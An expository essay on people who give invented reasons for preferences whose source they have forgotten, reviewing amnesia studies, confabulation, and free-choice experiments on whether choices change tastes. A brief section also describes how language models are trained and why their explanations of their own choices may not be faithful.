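# Invented reasons for preferences whose source has been forgotten

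## What it is to invent a reason for a preference

People can usually say why they like or dislike something, but the reason they give may have nothing to do with how the preference began. Suppose a five-year-old boy eats mussels and spends the night vomiting. Thirty years later he still refuses mussels, though he has long forgotten that night. When a friend asks why he won't eat them, he says he dislikes the texture, and he believes it. The answer is sensible, since mussels are rubbery, but he enjoys squid, which is rubbery too, so texture probably doesn't explain his refusal.

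Apart from the forgetting, the story is ordinary. Many adults avoid foods that upset their stomachs in childhood, according to *Another Example of Conditioned Taste Aversion*, a paper mainly about snails. Psychologists call this effect conditioned taste aversion. *Classical Conditioning* describes how the psychologist Martin Seligman ate filet mignon with béarnaise sauce, fell ill that night and blamed the sauce. Flu later turned out to be the more likely cause, but the aversion stayed, and the sauce itself now tasted bad to him. Seligman remembered the dinner, so his case shows that a preference can persist despite what a person knows about its origin.

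The man who refuses mussels knows his preference, which is a stable tendency to avoid them, but he doesn't know its source, meaning the experience that produced it. He could still know what would justify avoiding mussels, because anyone can work out, without knowing his past, that a rubbery texture is a fair reason to leave a dish alone. The friend who asks "why?" could want either the source or the justification. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti (2017) argues in *Stranger than Fiction* that people who explain their choices wrongly usually still know what they chose, but don't know how the choice came about.

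### Feeling that outlasts the event

The boy lost his explicit memory of the night he vomited but kept an implicit one. Explicit memory is memory a person can consciously recall and report. Implicit memory is the effect of past experience on behaviour or feeling without conscious recall. *Implicit Memory* (Schacter, 1987) surveyed the early evidence for the distinction, and *Functional Amnesia* (Schacter and Kihlstrom, 1989) tied it to how researchers test for each kind. To test explicit memory, researchers ask a person to think back to an earlier experience. To test implicit memory, they don't mention the experience and instead look for its effects on what the person does.

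Healthy people can forget where a preference came from and still keep the preference. In people with anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories that can be consciously recalled, this happens every day. The damage lies somewhere along a chain of brain structures that runs from the hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe, through a bundle of fibres called the fornix towards the middle of the brain. Moore and Turnbull (2022), in *Like a rolling stone*, describe a patient, GA, who was 19 when surgeons cut part of his fornix while removing a cyst. His mother died soon afterwards, and he went to her funeral but kept no memory of it.

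Korsakoff's syndrome is a lasting amnesia caused by a shortage of thiamine (vitamin B1), most often after long alcohol abuse. In *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, Kopelman (2023) defends a definition in which memory and learning are affected far more than the rest of the mind, in a patient who is otherwise alert. One of his patients, a 47-year-old receptionist, scored 115 on an intelligence test, the same as her estimated level before the illness, but her memory index was below 50, on a scale where the average is 100. Someone in her position can follow a question about her tastes and answer fluently, but she may lack memories of the experiences that the answer should draw on. This can apply to older tastes too, because the syndrome usually also removes memories from the 25 years or more before it began.

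A feeling can outlast the memory of the event that caused it, partly because the brain learns the two in different places. In fear conditioning, an experimenter repeatedly presents a neutral signal, such as a tone, just before something unpleasant. The experimenter then checks whether the person's skin begins to sweat slightly at the signal, and whether the person can say which signal came before the unpleasant event. *Phase-Synchronized Stimulus Presentation Augments Contingency Knowledge and Affective Evaluation* summarises an older result from this kind of experiment. Patients with damage to both amygdalae, a pair of structures next to the hippocampi, could identify the signal but did not sweat, while patients with damage to both hippocampi sweated but could not identify the signal. Sweating measures arousal, which falls well short of a settled dislike, but these results are hard to explain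 if a feeling always depends on recalling the event behind it.

Moore and Turnbull go further and hold that people with profound amnesia can learn the emotional value of experiences and use it to make decisions. Psychologists call this value valence, the positive or negative feeling attached to a person or thing. Their own evidence comes from psychotherapy. GA attended 56 weekly sessions over 18 months and, like an earlier patient, JL, seemed to form a working relationship with his therapist. This evidence is weaker than the conditioning result because it rests on two patients and one of the two people reporting it is the therapist.

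### Two senses of "confabulation"

Doctors first used the word "confabulation" for the false memories of patients with amnesia, and many still use it almost only in that sense. A current clinical definition, in *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia*, covers statements and actions that unintentionally conflict with the patient's history, background and situation. Clinicians call a confabulation "provoked" when it answers a direct question and "spontaneous" when nothing outside the patient prompts it.

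Moscovitch, in *Confabulation*, prints a 1987 interview with HW, a 61-year-old man who had widespread frontal lobe damage after a brain haemorrhage. HW said he had been married for about four months, but the true figure was over thirty years. He also said, correctly, that he had four children, and gave roughly correct ages for two of them, 32 and 22. He laughed at the mismatch himself. When the interviewer asked how he had come to have these children in four months, he said they were adopted. Moscovitch calls the four months a primary confabulation, an honest but wrong answer, and the adoption a secondary one, which explains away the conflict between the first answer and something else the patient knows. The adoption is closer to an invented reason, because HW had been asked to account for something, but he was explaining a supposed fact about his life, not a preference.

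Amnesic patients who confabulate may not be doing so to fill gaps in their memory. In *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, Schnider, von Däniken and Gutbrod (1996) asked 16 amnesic patients about things that do not exist. According to the abstract, those who confabulated were no more likely to answer than the others, which is evidence against the gap-filling explanation, at least for this kind of question. The study also compared two kinds of confabulation. Patients counted as spontaneous confabulators if they had ever acted on their confabulations, and provoked confabulation was measured by the number of wrong items they produced in a word-learning test. Each kind occurred without the other, so the researchers concluded that the two are separate disorders. The sample was small, and that conclusion is not settled. According to Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation*, some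 authors regard spontaneous confabulation as merely the more severe form of one disorder.

Amnesia can occur without confabulation. Moore and Turnbull note that confabulation seems to be absent after damage to the hippocampi and common after damage further forward along the chain. Kopelman writes that spontaneous confabulation usually subsides between nine months and three years after it starts, although an earlier study of his found that momentary confabulation persisted in half of his Korsakoff patients. An amnesic patient who cannot recall why she dislikes someone may therefore say that she does not know.

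Philosophers, and psychologists who study self-knowledge, use "confabulation" more broadly and apply it to healthy people. Bortolotti quotes a definition by Max Coltheart and Martha Turner, in which a person confabulates when, with no wish to deceive, he answers a question whose answer he does not know or cannot reach instead of admitting ignorance. Her own account concerns explanations of attitudes and choices. It requires that the person be ignorant of some key causes of the attitude or choice, and make a claim about its causes that the evidence does not support. Often the person then adopts further false beliefs that fit the claim. In one of her examples, a company director picks Tim over an equally good candidate, Arya, because of an unconscious bias. The director says that Tim was more confident, and comes to believe it.

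The clinical patient is typically wrong about what happened, while the director is wrong only about why it happened. (Choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they did not make, fits neither description neatly.) Bortolotti calls both confabulation because in each case the speaker lacks information and sincerely offers something plausible in its place. She prefers to define confabulation by its lack of grounding rather than its falsity, since a person with no access to the evidence can still be right by luck. Both cases therefore fit a definition of confabulation as an account, offered without intent to deceive, that is not grounded in the relevant evidence.

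### A test in four parts

For someone to have invented a reason for a preference, four things must hold.

1. The preference has a known cause.
2. The cause is unavailable to the one who is asked.
3. The one who is asked offers a reason, without intent to deceive.
4. The reason is not the cause.

We know that the man who refuses mussels meets the first condition only because the example gives his history. In a real case, someone else, such as a parent, would have to remember it.

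Bortolotti distinguishes several forms of unavailability, using a classification by the philosopher Ema Sullivan-Bissett. An amnesic patient's lost afternoon is strictly unavailable, because she cannot retrieve it. The director might attend a workshop on hiring bias and still refuse to believe that she is biased, because the belief would hurt. Other people know of the true cause but dismiss it as too silly to be relevant. Only strict unavailability clearly satisfies the second condition.

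Observers have to infer whether a person is sincere, and the person's conduct helps them do so. Moscovitch mentions a patient who mistook the hospital for his workplace and treated the nurses as office staff, and it is hard to suppose that he was pretending.

It is hardest of the four to show that the reason given is not the cause. Bortolotti imagines three shoppers who each choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and, when asked why, say it was the brightest. Roberto chose it because of its position but doesn't know this, and he confabulates. Sylvia chose it because she believed it was the brightest, so she is wrong about the stockings but correct about why she chose them. Swati, like Roberto, chose by position, but she took the question as a request for a good reason and supplied one. Because all three give the same answer, its wording can't be used to tell the cases apart.

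The position of the stockings might have made them look brighter to Sylvia, as Bortolotti allows. If so, her answer is a real part of why she chose them, but it leaves out the effect of their position. Seligman's aversion to the sauce had the same structure. If a night of vomiting made the feel of mussels disgusting, then "it's the texture" is a true report of what now puts the man off. It would be fairer to call that answer incomplete than invented. Preferences can also have several causes at once, so finding one does not rule out the others. The man may have disliked rubbery food a little before he was ever ill.

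An experimenter can remove much of this uncertainty by planting a cause for some people and not for others, then comparing it with the reasons people give. Suppose 80 of 100 people who had the planted experience avoid a dish, compared with 30 of 100 similar people who did not have it. The experience then accounts for at least 50 of the 80 avoiders, and if nearly all 80 say they avoid the dish because of its texture, most of them have left out something that made the difference. But as many as 30 of them might have avoided the dish anyway, perhaps because of its texture, and the totals do not show which 30. Planting a cause therefore gives good evidence that people in a group misstate their reasons, but weaker evidence about any one of them. It also does not rule out a case like Sylvia's unless the experimenter checks whether the planted experience changed how the dish seemed to people.

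### What a language model has in place of a past

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also give reasons for their choices. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and its output depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. In the first and longest stage, the model predicts the next piece of an existing text and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct piece more probable, repeating this across an enormous quantity of writing. Later stages reward some kinds of answer over others. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a chosen set of examples. This changes the weights again, so an experimenter can use it to plant a preference. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, and the output depends on them and on the model's context, which consists of its instructions, the conversation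 so far, any documents supplied, and whatever the model has already written. Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, called a chain of thought, which becomes part of the context and can affect the answer.

A model's weights don't record what effect each training example had. Each example changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and later examples change the same weights again. The developer may keep the training data and logs, but the model cannot consult them unless someone puts them into its context. Models can sometimes recite passages from their training texts word for word, but a recited passage doesn't show when the model was trained on it or what tendency it helped to create. The "memory" features of some chatbots store notes from earlier conversations, not records of training. When someone asks a model why it prefers one option to another, its answer comes from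 the weights and the context. The answer may still be faithful, meaning that it names what in fact drove the choice, because a model could have picked up accurate information about its own tendencies without any record of how it acquired them. There is dispute over whether an unfaithful explanation should be called confabulation, partly because it is unclear what sincerity would be in a language model.

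## Amnesic patients asked why they like or avoid someone

An experimenter who wants to create a preference in a healthy person usually has to disguise what is going on, because a person who remembers the cause can name it when asked. With an amnesic patient, the experimenter can work openly and let the patient forget. If a liking or an aversion remains afterwards, only the experimenter knows its source.

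### A good man and a bad man

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from Johnson, Kim and Risse's *Do alcoholic Korsakoff's syndrome patients acquire affective reactions?* (1985). An affective reaction is a feeling, such as liking or distaste. The researchers compared patients with Korsakoff's syndrome to two control groups of similar age and education, one of alcoholics without the syndrome and one of non-alcoholics. They included the alcoholic controls because years of heavy drinking might change a person's judgement even without amnesia.

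*The Role of Forgetting in Undermining Good Intentions* (Olson, Heberlein and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments. In the second, participants saw photographs of two men and learned an invented biography of each. One man had done noble things, such as saving someone's life, and the other had done vile things, such as abusing his wife. The amnesic patients saw the two faces again on three occasions, the first after two hours and the last after twenty days. Each time, they said which man they liked better and which was nicer. Between 78% and 89% of them liked the good man better, depending on the session. The figure was 78% in the last session, when the patients could recall almost nothing of either biography. They also rated the bad man less favourably.

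Someone guessing would pick the good man half the time, so the strength of the 78% result depends on the number of patients. The smallest group that could produce both percentages is nine, with seven choosing the good man in one session and eight in another. With nine patients, guessing would produce seven or more choices of the good man about 9% of the time. With 18, it would produce the equivalent result less than 2% of the time. The last session could therefore be fairly weak evidence on its own. The ratings and the earlier sessions support the same conclusion, but the sessions are not independent because the same patients answered each time.

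Repeated testing could help explain why the preference lasted for twenty days. A patient who picked the good man after two hours may have gone on liking him partly because of that choice. Amnesic patients who re-ranked art prints showed a similar shift in preference after choices they had forgotten. But repeated testing can't explain why most patients picked the good man the first time.

Some patients may also have remembered a little more than they could report. A person who cannot recall a story can still have a vague sense that one of the men did something shameful. The patient's preference would then rest partly on knowledge and not only on feeling. Asking which of the two men had saved a life would not have settled the matter, because a patient could have answered correctly just by picking the man they liked more.

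### Why the patients' ratings were milder

The patients' impressions of the two men were less extreme than the controls'. One explanation is that the controls still remembered the stories. A control who remembers that a man beat his wife can rate him harshly even if the initial disgust has faded, whereas a patient who has forgotten the story can only go by the feeling.

Another possibility is that Korsakoff patients give muted or unreliable ratings of emotional material in general. Labudda, Todorovski and colleagues (2008), in *Judgment and memory performance for emotional stimuli*, found that such patients had difficulty with affective judgments because they had trouble classifying neutral material. They also remembered emotional material no better than neutral material, which may be why patients remembered so little of such lurid biographies. *Korsakoff's syndrome*, a review of the disorder,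 lists apathy and impairments of emotion and social understanding among its symptoms. An apathetic patient might well give both men a score near the middle of the scale.

The first of the two experiments counts somewhat against general flatness. Johnson and colleagues played unfamiliar melodies to the same participants and, five minutes later, asked them to choose between melodies they had heard and new ones. Hearing a melody before made the Korsakoff patients like it more, by as much as it did the controls, though the patients were much worse at recognising which melodies they had heard. So the patients could acquire at least one kind of preference at full strength. But a melody only has to be heard, while a biography has to be understood and attached to the right face, and the delay was five minutes for the melodies and twenty days for the biographies.

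In the biography experiment, a patient's feelings favoured the man who deserved to be liked. But feeling and considered judgement can differ, as Olson and colleagues showed with healthy people. They had 23 students read about strangers, some lucky (one found five dollars on the ground) and some unlucky (one spent three hours stuck in a lift). The students immediately rated how much they liked each stranger on a scale from 1 to 6. They liked the unlucky slightly more, at 4.00 against 3.79, which the researchers attributed to deliberate sympathy. Other students, who had to hold a pattern in mind while they judged, showed no such sympathy. After a delay between reading and judging, both younger and older adults preferred the lucky.

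According to the researchers, good fortune leaves a pleasant association with a face, and people correct for it only while they remember that luck was involved. An amnesic patient might therefore like someone for a reason the patient would have rejected at the time. If the patient then said the stranger seemed a decent sort, they would be presenting an effect of luck as a judgement of character.

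### Did they say it was his looks?

Retellings of the biography experiment often add that the patients, when asked why they preferred the good man, said something about his appearance. This would be a clear example of an invented reason, since the patients would be citing his looks to explain a preference that came from a biography they had forgotten. Neither the abstract of the experiment nor the account by Olson and colleagues mentions this. The patients may still have been asked, because an abstract leaves out a great deal, but the evidence that they cited his appearance is far weaker than the evidence that they preferred him.

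A patient might say he prefers the good man because he has a nicer face. An experimenter can test this by giving the good biography to one photograph for half of the patients and to the other photograph for the rest. If patients still tend to prefer whichever man had the good biography, his original looks can't explain the preference.

In *Robust learning of affective trait associations with faces* (2008), Todorov and Olson paired trustworthy-looking and untrustworthy-looking faces with descriptions of good or bad behaviour, so that some faces of each type appeared with each kind of behaviour. Participants later rated the faces for trustworthiness, likeability and competence. They gave better ratings to faces that had appeared with good behaviour, whether or not the faces looked trustworthy. A patient with damage to the hippocampus also showed this effect.

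With this design, an experimenter could test an answer about looks much more directly. Suppose a patient calls a man likeable and, when asked why, says he has an honest face. The experimenter can show the same photograph to people who never read about the man's behaviour. If most of them think he looks shifty, the kind deed the patient read about is a better explanation of the liking than the man's face.

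Even then, the patient might be in the same position as Sylvia with the stockings. Learning that a man is kind may change how his face looks to the patient, and the change could outlast the memory of his kindness. To distinguish this from a made-up answer, researchers would need to measure how the face looks to the patient before and after hearing the description, separately from asking whether the patient likes the man.

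### Boswell and the people he met

Tranel and Damasio tested a patient, whom they call Boswell, with real people rather than photographs and sentences. As Olson and colleagues retell it, one experimenter was consistently nice to him over several days of testing, one was neutral, and one was curt and unfriendly. Boswell did not recall meeting any of them. But when choosing whom to deal with, he preferred the nice experimenter to the neutral one, and the neutral one to the unfriendly one.

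The neutral experimenter helps show what Boswell learned. If he had chosen only between a kind person and an unfriendly one, his choice could have reflected a liking for the first, an aversion to the second, or both. He preferred the kind experimenter to the neutral one and the neutral one to the unfriendly one, so he seems to have learned both a liking and an aversion. But he is only one patient, and the experimenters differed in more than how they behaved. A stronger study would repeat the test on another patient, with the same experimenters in swapped roles.

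In *The Covert Learning of Affective Valence* (1993), Tranel and Damasio argue that Boswell's severe amnesia made the demonstration possible. He had lost the whole medial temporal lobe on both sides, along with connected areas of cortex in the front of the temporal lobes and the middle of the frontal lobes, and was severely impaired in learning facts of any kind, including faces. In people who can learn facts normally or with only partial impairment, they say, remembered facts will influence the choice. This is also a concern with the Korsakoff patients, who might have remembered some of the biographies. Boswell's case is better evidence that feeling alone can guide a choice, though the Korsakoff experiment tested more people.

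His case conflicts with the study of faces over which parts of the brain such learning requires. Boswell's damage included both amygdalae, so Tranel and Damasio concluded that a person can learn to associate strangers with good or bad feelings without them. Todorov and Olson tested a second patient, whose damage extended to the amygdala and the temporal pole (the front tip of the temporal lobe), and found no effect of the good and bad behaviour. They concluded that these regions matter for attaching feelings to faces, which fits the older conditioning result for patients with damage to both amygdalae.

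Both findings could be right. Boswell spent days with people who repeatedly pleased or annoyed him in small ways, whereas the patients in the face study read single sentences about strangers. Repeated personal experience might affect preferences through parts of the brain that reading a sentence doesn't engage. The two patients may also have differed in some way the scans don't show. With one patient on each side, nobody can tell which explanation is correct. The safest conclusion is the narrow one the studies share, that damage to the hippocampus doesn't prevent someone from learning to like or dislike a person.

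Long-term therapy may show the same learning outside the laboratory. JL, the amnesic patient mentioned earlier, appeared to form a working relationship with his therapist, as one would expect if good feeling towards a person can build up across forgotten meetings. But JL had no second, unfriendly therapist for comparison, and a patient may settle into a familiar routine, or respond to the therapist's warmth afresh each week, without having learned to like anyone. What such a patient says about the therapist is also hard to interpret, because the cause of any liking is unknown and the patient's explanation can't be checked against it.

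Neither the study's abstract nor the retelling by Olson and colleagues includes Boswell's own explanation of his choices. The choices show that he had a preference, but not whether he would have given a reason for it, such as the nice experimenter's smile.

### A pin, a packed bag and an epidemic

Most of the surviving answers are remarks that a doctor or researcher happened to write down. Nobody recorded how many patients gave a reason, how many said they didn't know, or how hard the questioner had to push. The remarks can still show what a patient is capable of saying, if we read the wording closely.

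The oldest of these cases, which the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède published in 1911, involves a woman with Korsakoff's syndrome. He pricked her with a pin hidden in his hand. She was later reluctant to shake hands with him but did not remember the pinprick, as Diamond, Campbell and colleagues (2007) recount in *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing*. When he pressed her for a reason, she is usually said to have answered that people sometimes hide pins in their hands.

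This is a general remark about people. She didn't say that he had hidden a pin or that anyone had pricked her, as she surely would have if she remembered the event. But the thought of a pin is unlikely to have come to her by chance, because people rarely think of pins when someone offers a hand. Most likely, she had kept some information from the event but did not recognise it as a memory. Claparède distinguished remembering something from inferring it or merely knowing it, and her answer seems to have the content of a memory without the experience of remembering.

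If her answer was reported accurately, it was also very nearly correct, because she drew back on account of a hidden pin. Her case therefore fails the last part of the four-part test, even though it is probably the most famous example of an aversion whose source the patient has forgotten. It shows that a person's explanation can still reflect an event they no longer remember.

H.M., perhaps the most studied amnesic patient, gave a more tentative answer. He had lost the ability to form new conscious memories after a surgeon, William Scoville, removed parts of both his temporal lobes to treat epilepsy. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) describe travelling with him to Boston while his mother was in hospital. His father had taken him to see her that morning, for the third time in a week. H.M. seemed to remember none of the visits, but he kept saying that he felt a little uneasy and wondered whether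 something was wrong with one of his parents, though he couldn't say which.

When the researchers asked who had packed his bag, he said it seemed like his mother, but that he wasn't sure. He reasoned that if something was wrong with her, it could have been his father, who had in fact packed it. He had started from the usual arrangement, in which his mother packed the bag, noticed that it conflicted with his unease, and worked out what would follow if the unease was justified. He never offered a story to explain the feeling, although it would have been easy to in his situation.

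H.M.'s unease was not a preference, and it may have included a little factual knowledge from the visits. Milner and colleagues write that he had a vague idea that something might have happened to his mother. If he did retain some knowledge, his caution is more striking, because he didn't use it to invent an explanation.

HW, the man with frontal lobe damage who explained his grown-up children by saying they were adopted, answered with much less caution. In an interview that Moscovitch (1989) transcribed, the questioner asked him why there were beds in the building. HW said "they" had put them in since an epidemic broke out. When the questioner asked what epidemic, he gave no answer. He also said he had been there only since the day before, and gave the date as 30 September 1987, though it was May of that year.

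HW's explanation involving an epidemic is much closer than H.M.'s reasoning to what people usually mean by confabulation. He did not know the explanation for the fact in front of him, but he offered one without any sign of doubt. He said nothing more when questioned, which suggests that he made it up on the spot and had no larger false story behind it. However, he was explaining some furniture, not his feelings about a person. He might have done the same if asked why he disliked a particular nurse, but nobody seems to have tried this.

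### Whether frontal damage makes the difference

The location of their brain damage may explain why H.M. hedged and HW invented an answer. H.M. had lost parts of his temporal lobes, whereas HW's damage was frontal and spared the inner parts of the temporal lobes, which contain the hippocampi. On one account of confabulation, a person needs the frontal lobes to search memory in an organised way and to check whether what comes to mind makes sense. Someone who searches and checks badly will give answers that another amnesic patient would hold back.

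Korsakoff's syndrome makes a messy test of this idea because patients can have problems besides amnesia. Structural scans suggest that the amnesia comes from damage to the midline of the diencephalon, a region deep in the brain, and that damage alone would not be expected to cause frontal symptoms. But a structural scan can miss tissue that is intact and working poorly, so Plaisant, Shimamura and colleagues used another kind of scan to measure how much glucose, the brain's fuel, different regions consumed in five Korsakoff patients and nine alcoholic controls. *Korsakoff's syndrome* describes amnesia as the main feature, with further cognitive and behavioural problems in more severe cases. It also discusses executive dysfunction, a difficulty in planning, organising and checking what one does that clinicians often associate with the frontal lobes.

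*Confabulations in alcoholic Korsakoff patients* reports an interview study of 42 people with long-standing Korsakoff syndrome. As a group, they confabulated more than healthy people did when asked questions that tested several areas of memory, most of all about events in their own lives. If such a patient dislikes a man, the question "What has he done to you?" requires this kind of personal memory, while the patient can answer "What do you dislike about him?" from the man's face and manner.

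We therefore can't assume that the patients in the biography experiment invented reasons, since some may have been prone to confabulate and others not. Confabulation also tends to subside as the illness goes on, as Kopelman's patients showed, so two people with equally poor memory might answer differently if one fell ill last month and the other ten years ago.

A deeper difficulty with the frontal explanation is that it doesn't explain answers such as "he has a kind face" as well as it explains answers that a patient should reject after a moment's checking, such as HW's claim to have been married for four months. "He has a kind face" doesn't conflict with anything else the patient knows, and the patient can see the face. A person with healthy frontal lobes could say the same sort of thing, as the company director did when he credited Tim with more confidence than Arya. If patients with Korsakoff's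 syndrome really did explain their choice by the good man's looks, they may have been doing what healthy people do when they can't identify the cause of a preference, and frontal damage would have little to do with it.

The way the question is asked could matter as much as the brain damage. An experimenter who holds up two photographs and asks "Why do you like him better?" assumes that the patient has a reason, and the photographs show features the patient can easily cite as one. When H.M. was asked who had packed his bag, nothing he could see gave him the answer. Claparède kept pressing his patient for a reason. Someone who says "I don't know" to an open question may give a reason when asked a third time, perhaps only to be polite.

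Researchers could separate these explanations by teaching the same preferences to patients with damage confined to the hippocampus and to patients who also have frontal damage. They would use faces and descriptions like those of Todorov and Olson, wait until the patients had forgotten the descriptions, and then ask them why they preferred one face, telling them that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. If people invent reasons because of frontal damage, the patients with only hippocampal damage should admit ignorance much more often than the others. If both groups mention honest eyes and friendly smiles, as healthy people might, the cause has to be something the patients share with everyone else.

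## Amnesic patients whose tastes shifted after a choice they forgot

The patients in the biography experiment came to prefer one man to another because of what they had learned about them. People also acquire preferences from their own choices. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate eight appliances, then let each woman take home one of two that she had rated almost equally. In a second rating, the women scored the appliance they had chosen higher than before and the one they had turned down lower. Psychologists call this procedure the free-choice paradigm and the resulting gap between the two ratings the spread.

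An amnesic patient may forget a choice like this within minutes. If the patient's taste shifts anyway, their own behaviour is the source of the new preference, but they can't report that source. The two leading explanations of the spread both implied that this shouldn't happen.

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people feel uncomfortable when what they have done conflicts with what they think. A woman who liked a toaster and a coffee maker equally, and took the toaster, has given up something she wanted. She notices the discomfort, traces it to her choice, and relieves it by deciding that the toaster was better. To trace it to her choice, she has to remember choosing. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people infer their own attitudes from their behaviour, much as they infer other people's, without needing to feel any discomfort. The woman would infer that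 she likes the toaster because she took it, which also requires her to remember taking it.

### Ranking the same prints twice

In *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?* (2001), Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues tested 12 amnesic patients and 12 controls of similar age and education. Six patients had Korsakoff's syndrome and six had damage to the medial temporal lobes.

Each participant ranked two sets of 15 small art prints, one by Monet and the other by unknown Aboriginal artists, from most to least liked. While the participant spent three minutes naming American cities, the experimenter took four prints from whichever set the participant had sorted second, and paired the print ranked 4th with the one ranked 10th, and the 6th with the 12th.

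The participant then made six choices, each time saying which of two pairs they would rather hang at home. The fourth choice was between the two critical pairs, and the other five used new prints. After naming more cities, the participant ranked both sets again, based on how they felt at that moment. Finally, the experimenter asked them to pick out the four critical prints and say which they had chosen and which they had rejected.

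On average, the patients moved the chosen prints up by 1.13 places and the rejected prints down by 1.20, a spread of 2.33. The controls' spread was 1.98, which was not significantly different. If anything, memory seemed to reduce the shift, since the controls who picked out fewer of the critical prints shifted more.

Both groups were poor at picking out the four prints. The patients found 25% of them and the controls 33%, compared with 27% expected from guessing. For the prints they did find, the controls were right 91% of the time about whether they had chosen or rejected them, and the patients 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. These percentages are based on only about 12 prints for the patients and 16 for the controls. They are reasonable evidence that the patients had forgotten their choice, but they don't show that the controls remembered nearly all of theirs.

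The patients might have changed their minds as they chose, before they had time to forget. Lieberman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment to test whether the shift requires much conscious thought. They gave 32 Harvard students the same task and had half of them count low-pitched tones while choosing and re-ranking the prints. The spread was 1.35 for those who counted and 1.32 for those who didn't. Counting did take up some of their attention, since it cut the share of critical prints the students could pick out from 67% to 35%. The researchers concluded that the shift is fairly automatic, and that what looks to others like rationalising may feel to the person like an honest opinion.

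### A spread without any change of taste

In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen questioned whether the spread shows a change of taste. A rating is an imperfect measure of how much someone likes a thing, and a choice is another measure of the same thing. So when an experimenter sorts items into chosen and rejected, the chosen ones will tend to be those the person liked more from the start.

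Suppose that people's true liking for a print is either 5 or 7 out of 10, that both are equally common, and that every rating is randomly one point too high or one point too low. A print rated 6 could then be a 5 or a 7. If 100 people each rate two prints 6, about 50 of them really like one print two points more than the other, and they choose that one. When they rate the prints again, the new errors average out, so the chosen print gets 7 on average and the rejected print gets 5. The other 50 like their two prints equally, choose either one, and show no gap on average. Across all 100 people, the chosen print rises from 6 to 6.5 on average and the rejected print falls from 6 to 5.5, a spread of one point, even though nobody's taste has changed.

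This false spread would vanish if all 100 people had chosen by tossing a coin, so its size depends on how closely choices follow liking. Alós-Ferrer and Shi argue in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that Chen and Risen's general proof is incorrect, though they accept that a more limited version of the result holds. An error in the proof would not affect the example, which requires only noisy ratings and choices that partly follow liking.

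An experimenter can measure the false spread by having people rate everything twice before they choose. A choice can't alter a rating that came before it, so any spread between those two ratings must be false. If the spread is larger when people choose after the first rating and before the second, the extra spread is a real change. *When Flexibility Is Stable* (Coppin, Delplanque and colleagues, 2012) reports that Chen and Risen found no extra spread in their first test and a borderline amount in their second, while a later study by Izuma and colleagues found a significant amount. Experiments that secretly swap people's choices avoid the problem in another way, and they too suggest that choices can change preferences.

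Lieberman and colleagues, writing nine years before the objection, did not have people rank the prints twice before choosing. As a comparison, they looked at prints with the same starting ranks in the set that participants never chose from, and found almost no spread. This rules out a general drift in the rankings. But a false spread could not have appeared in that set, because no choice had sorted the prints by true liking. The objection would also predict the similar spreads in patients and controls, since a false spread doesn't depend on memory.

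### Only the choices people remembered

*Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* (Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues, 2017) reports the experiment with the control that had been missing. Episodic memory is memory for particular events in one's own life. Participants rated photographs of holiday destinations twice, from 1 to 8, and chose between destinations they had rated about equally. They made half of their choices between the two ratings and half after both.

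At the end, participants saw each destination on its own and said whether they had chosen or rejected it, and whether they were sure or had guessed. The researchers counted a choice as remembered only if the participant was right about both destinations in the pair, which would happen a quarter of the time by guessing.

In 20 healthy young adults, choosing widened the gap between their ratings of chosen and rejected destinations only when they remembered the choice. Brain scans during the second rating showed more activity in the left hippocampus for destinations they had already chosen between and later remembered. Chammat and colleagues suggest that people recall the earlier choice when they rate a destination again, and adjust the rating to match. If so, they still remember the source of their changed preference.

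The researchers then tested 12 patients with amnesic mild cognitive impairment, in their case memory loss from degenerative disease, and moderate shrinkage of the hippocampi. Like Lieberman's patients, they showed a large spread, but it was no larger than when they chose last. Lieberman's result could therefore have come entirely from noisy rankings.

It is less clear that the patients' tastes really shifted for the choices they remembered, because they remembered so few. They were right about 26.8% of pairs, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A patient who remembered 2.4% of the choices and guessed the rest would get the same score, and about nine in ten of that patient's correct answers would be lucky guesses. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis, counting a choice as remembered only if the patient was also sure of the answer. They again found no real shift for forgotten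 choices, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no shift as if there was one.

People may also guess what they chose from what they now like. Someone who has forgotten the choice but now prefers Rome to Lisbon may well answer that they chose Rome. If forgotten choices can change people's tastes, many of the pairs where this happened would count as remembered, and the pairs counted as forgotten would show little or no shift. Chammat and colleagues scored the answers in pairs partly to prevent this kind of guessing, since both destinations had started with similar ratings. But the ratings may no longer be similar by the time of the memory test, and a strong liking could make someone feel sure of their answer. The study gives good reason to doubt Lieberman's result, but weaker reason to think that a choice can change someone's taste only if they remember it.

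### Paying for bad smells

In an experiment by Coppin and colleagues, 35 students in Geneva rated 16 odours for pleasantness, chose between pairs of them, rated them again, and then took a surprise memory test. When they had chosen between two odours they liked about equally, their ratings of the two moved apart, even if they had forgotten the choice. The gap was still there a week later. But all of these choices came between the ratings, so the shift for forgotten choices could be another false spread. Chen and Risen's objection therefore bears on the conclusion about memory, though Coppin and colleagues say it doesn't. If nobody's taste changed, the experiment can't show that taste changes without memory of the choice.

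Their next experiment avoided the objection by making people decide before they smelled anything. Participants received twelve five-franc coins and smelled a different odour on each of 20 trials. Before each trial they decided whether to pay five francs, and they had to pay on exactly ten. Since they didn't know which odour was coming, their decision couldn't reflect how much they liked it. The researchers expected people who had paid for a bad smell to like it more afterwards, so they analysed only the half of the odours that each person had first rated least pleasant. Among these, the odours people had paid for did better in later ratings than the ones they had smelled for free, both that day and a week later.

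Participants were right 49% of the time when asked which odours they had paid for, no better than guessing. The researchers couldn't separate remembered payments from forgotten ones, but the group's tastes had shifted even though the group as a whole had no measurable memory of the payments. I would have expected participants to do better than guessing if the shift depended on memory.

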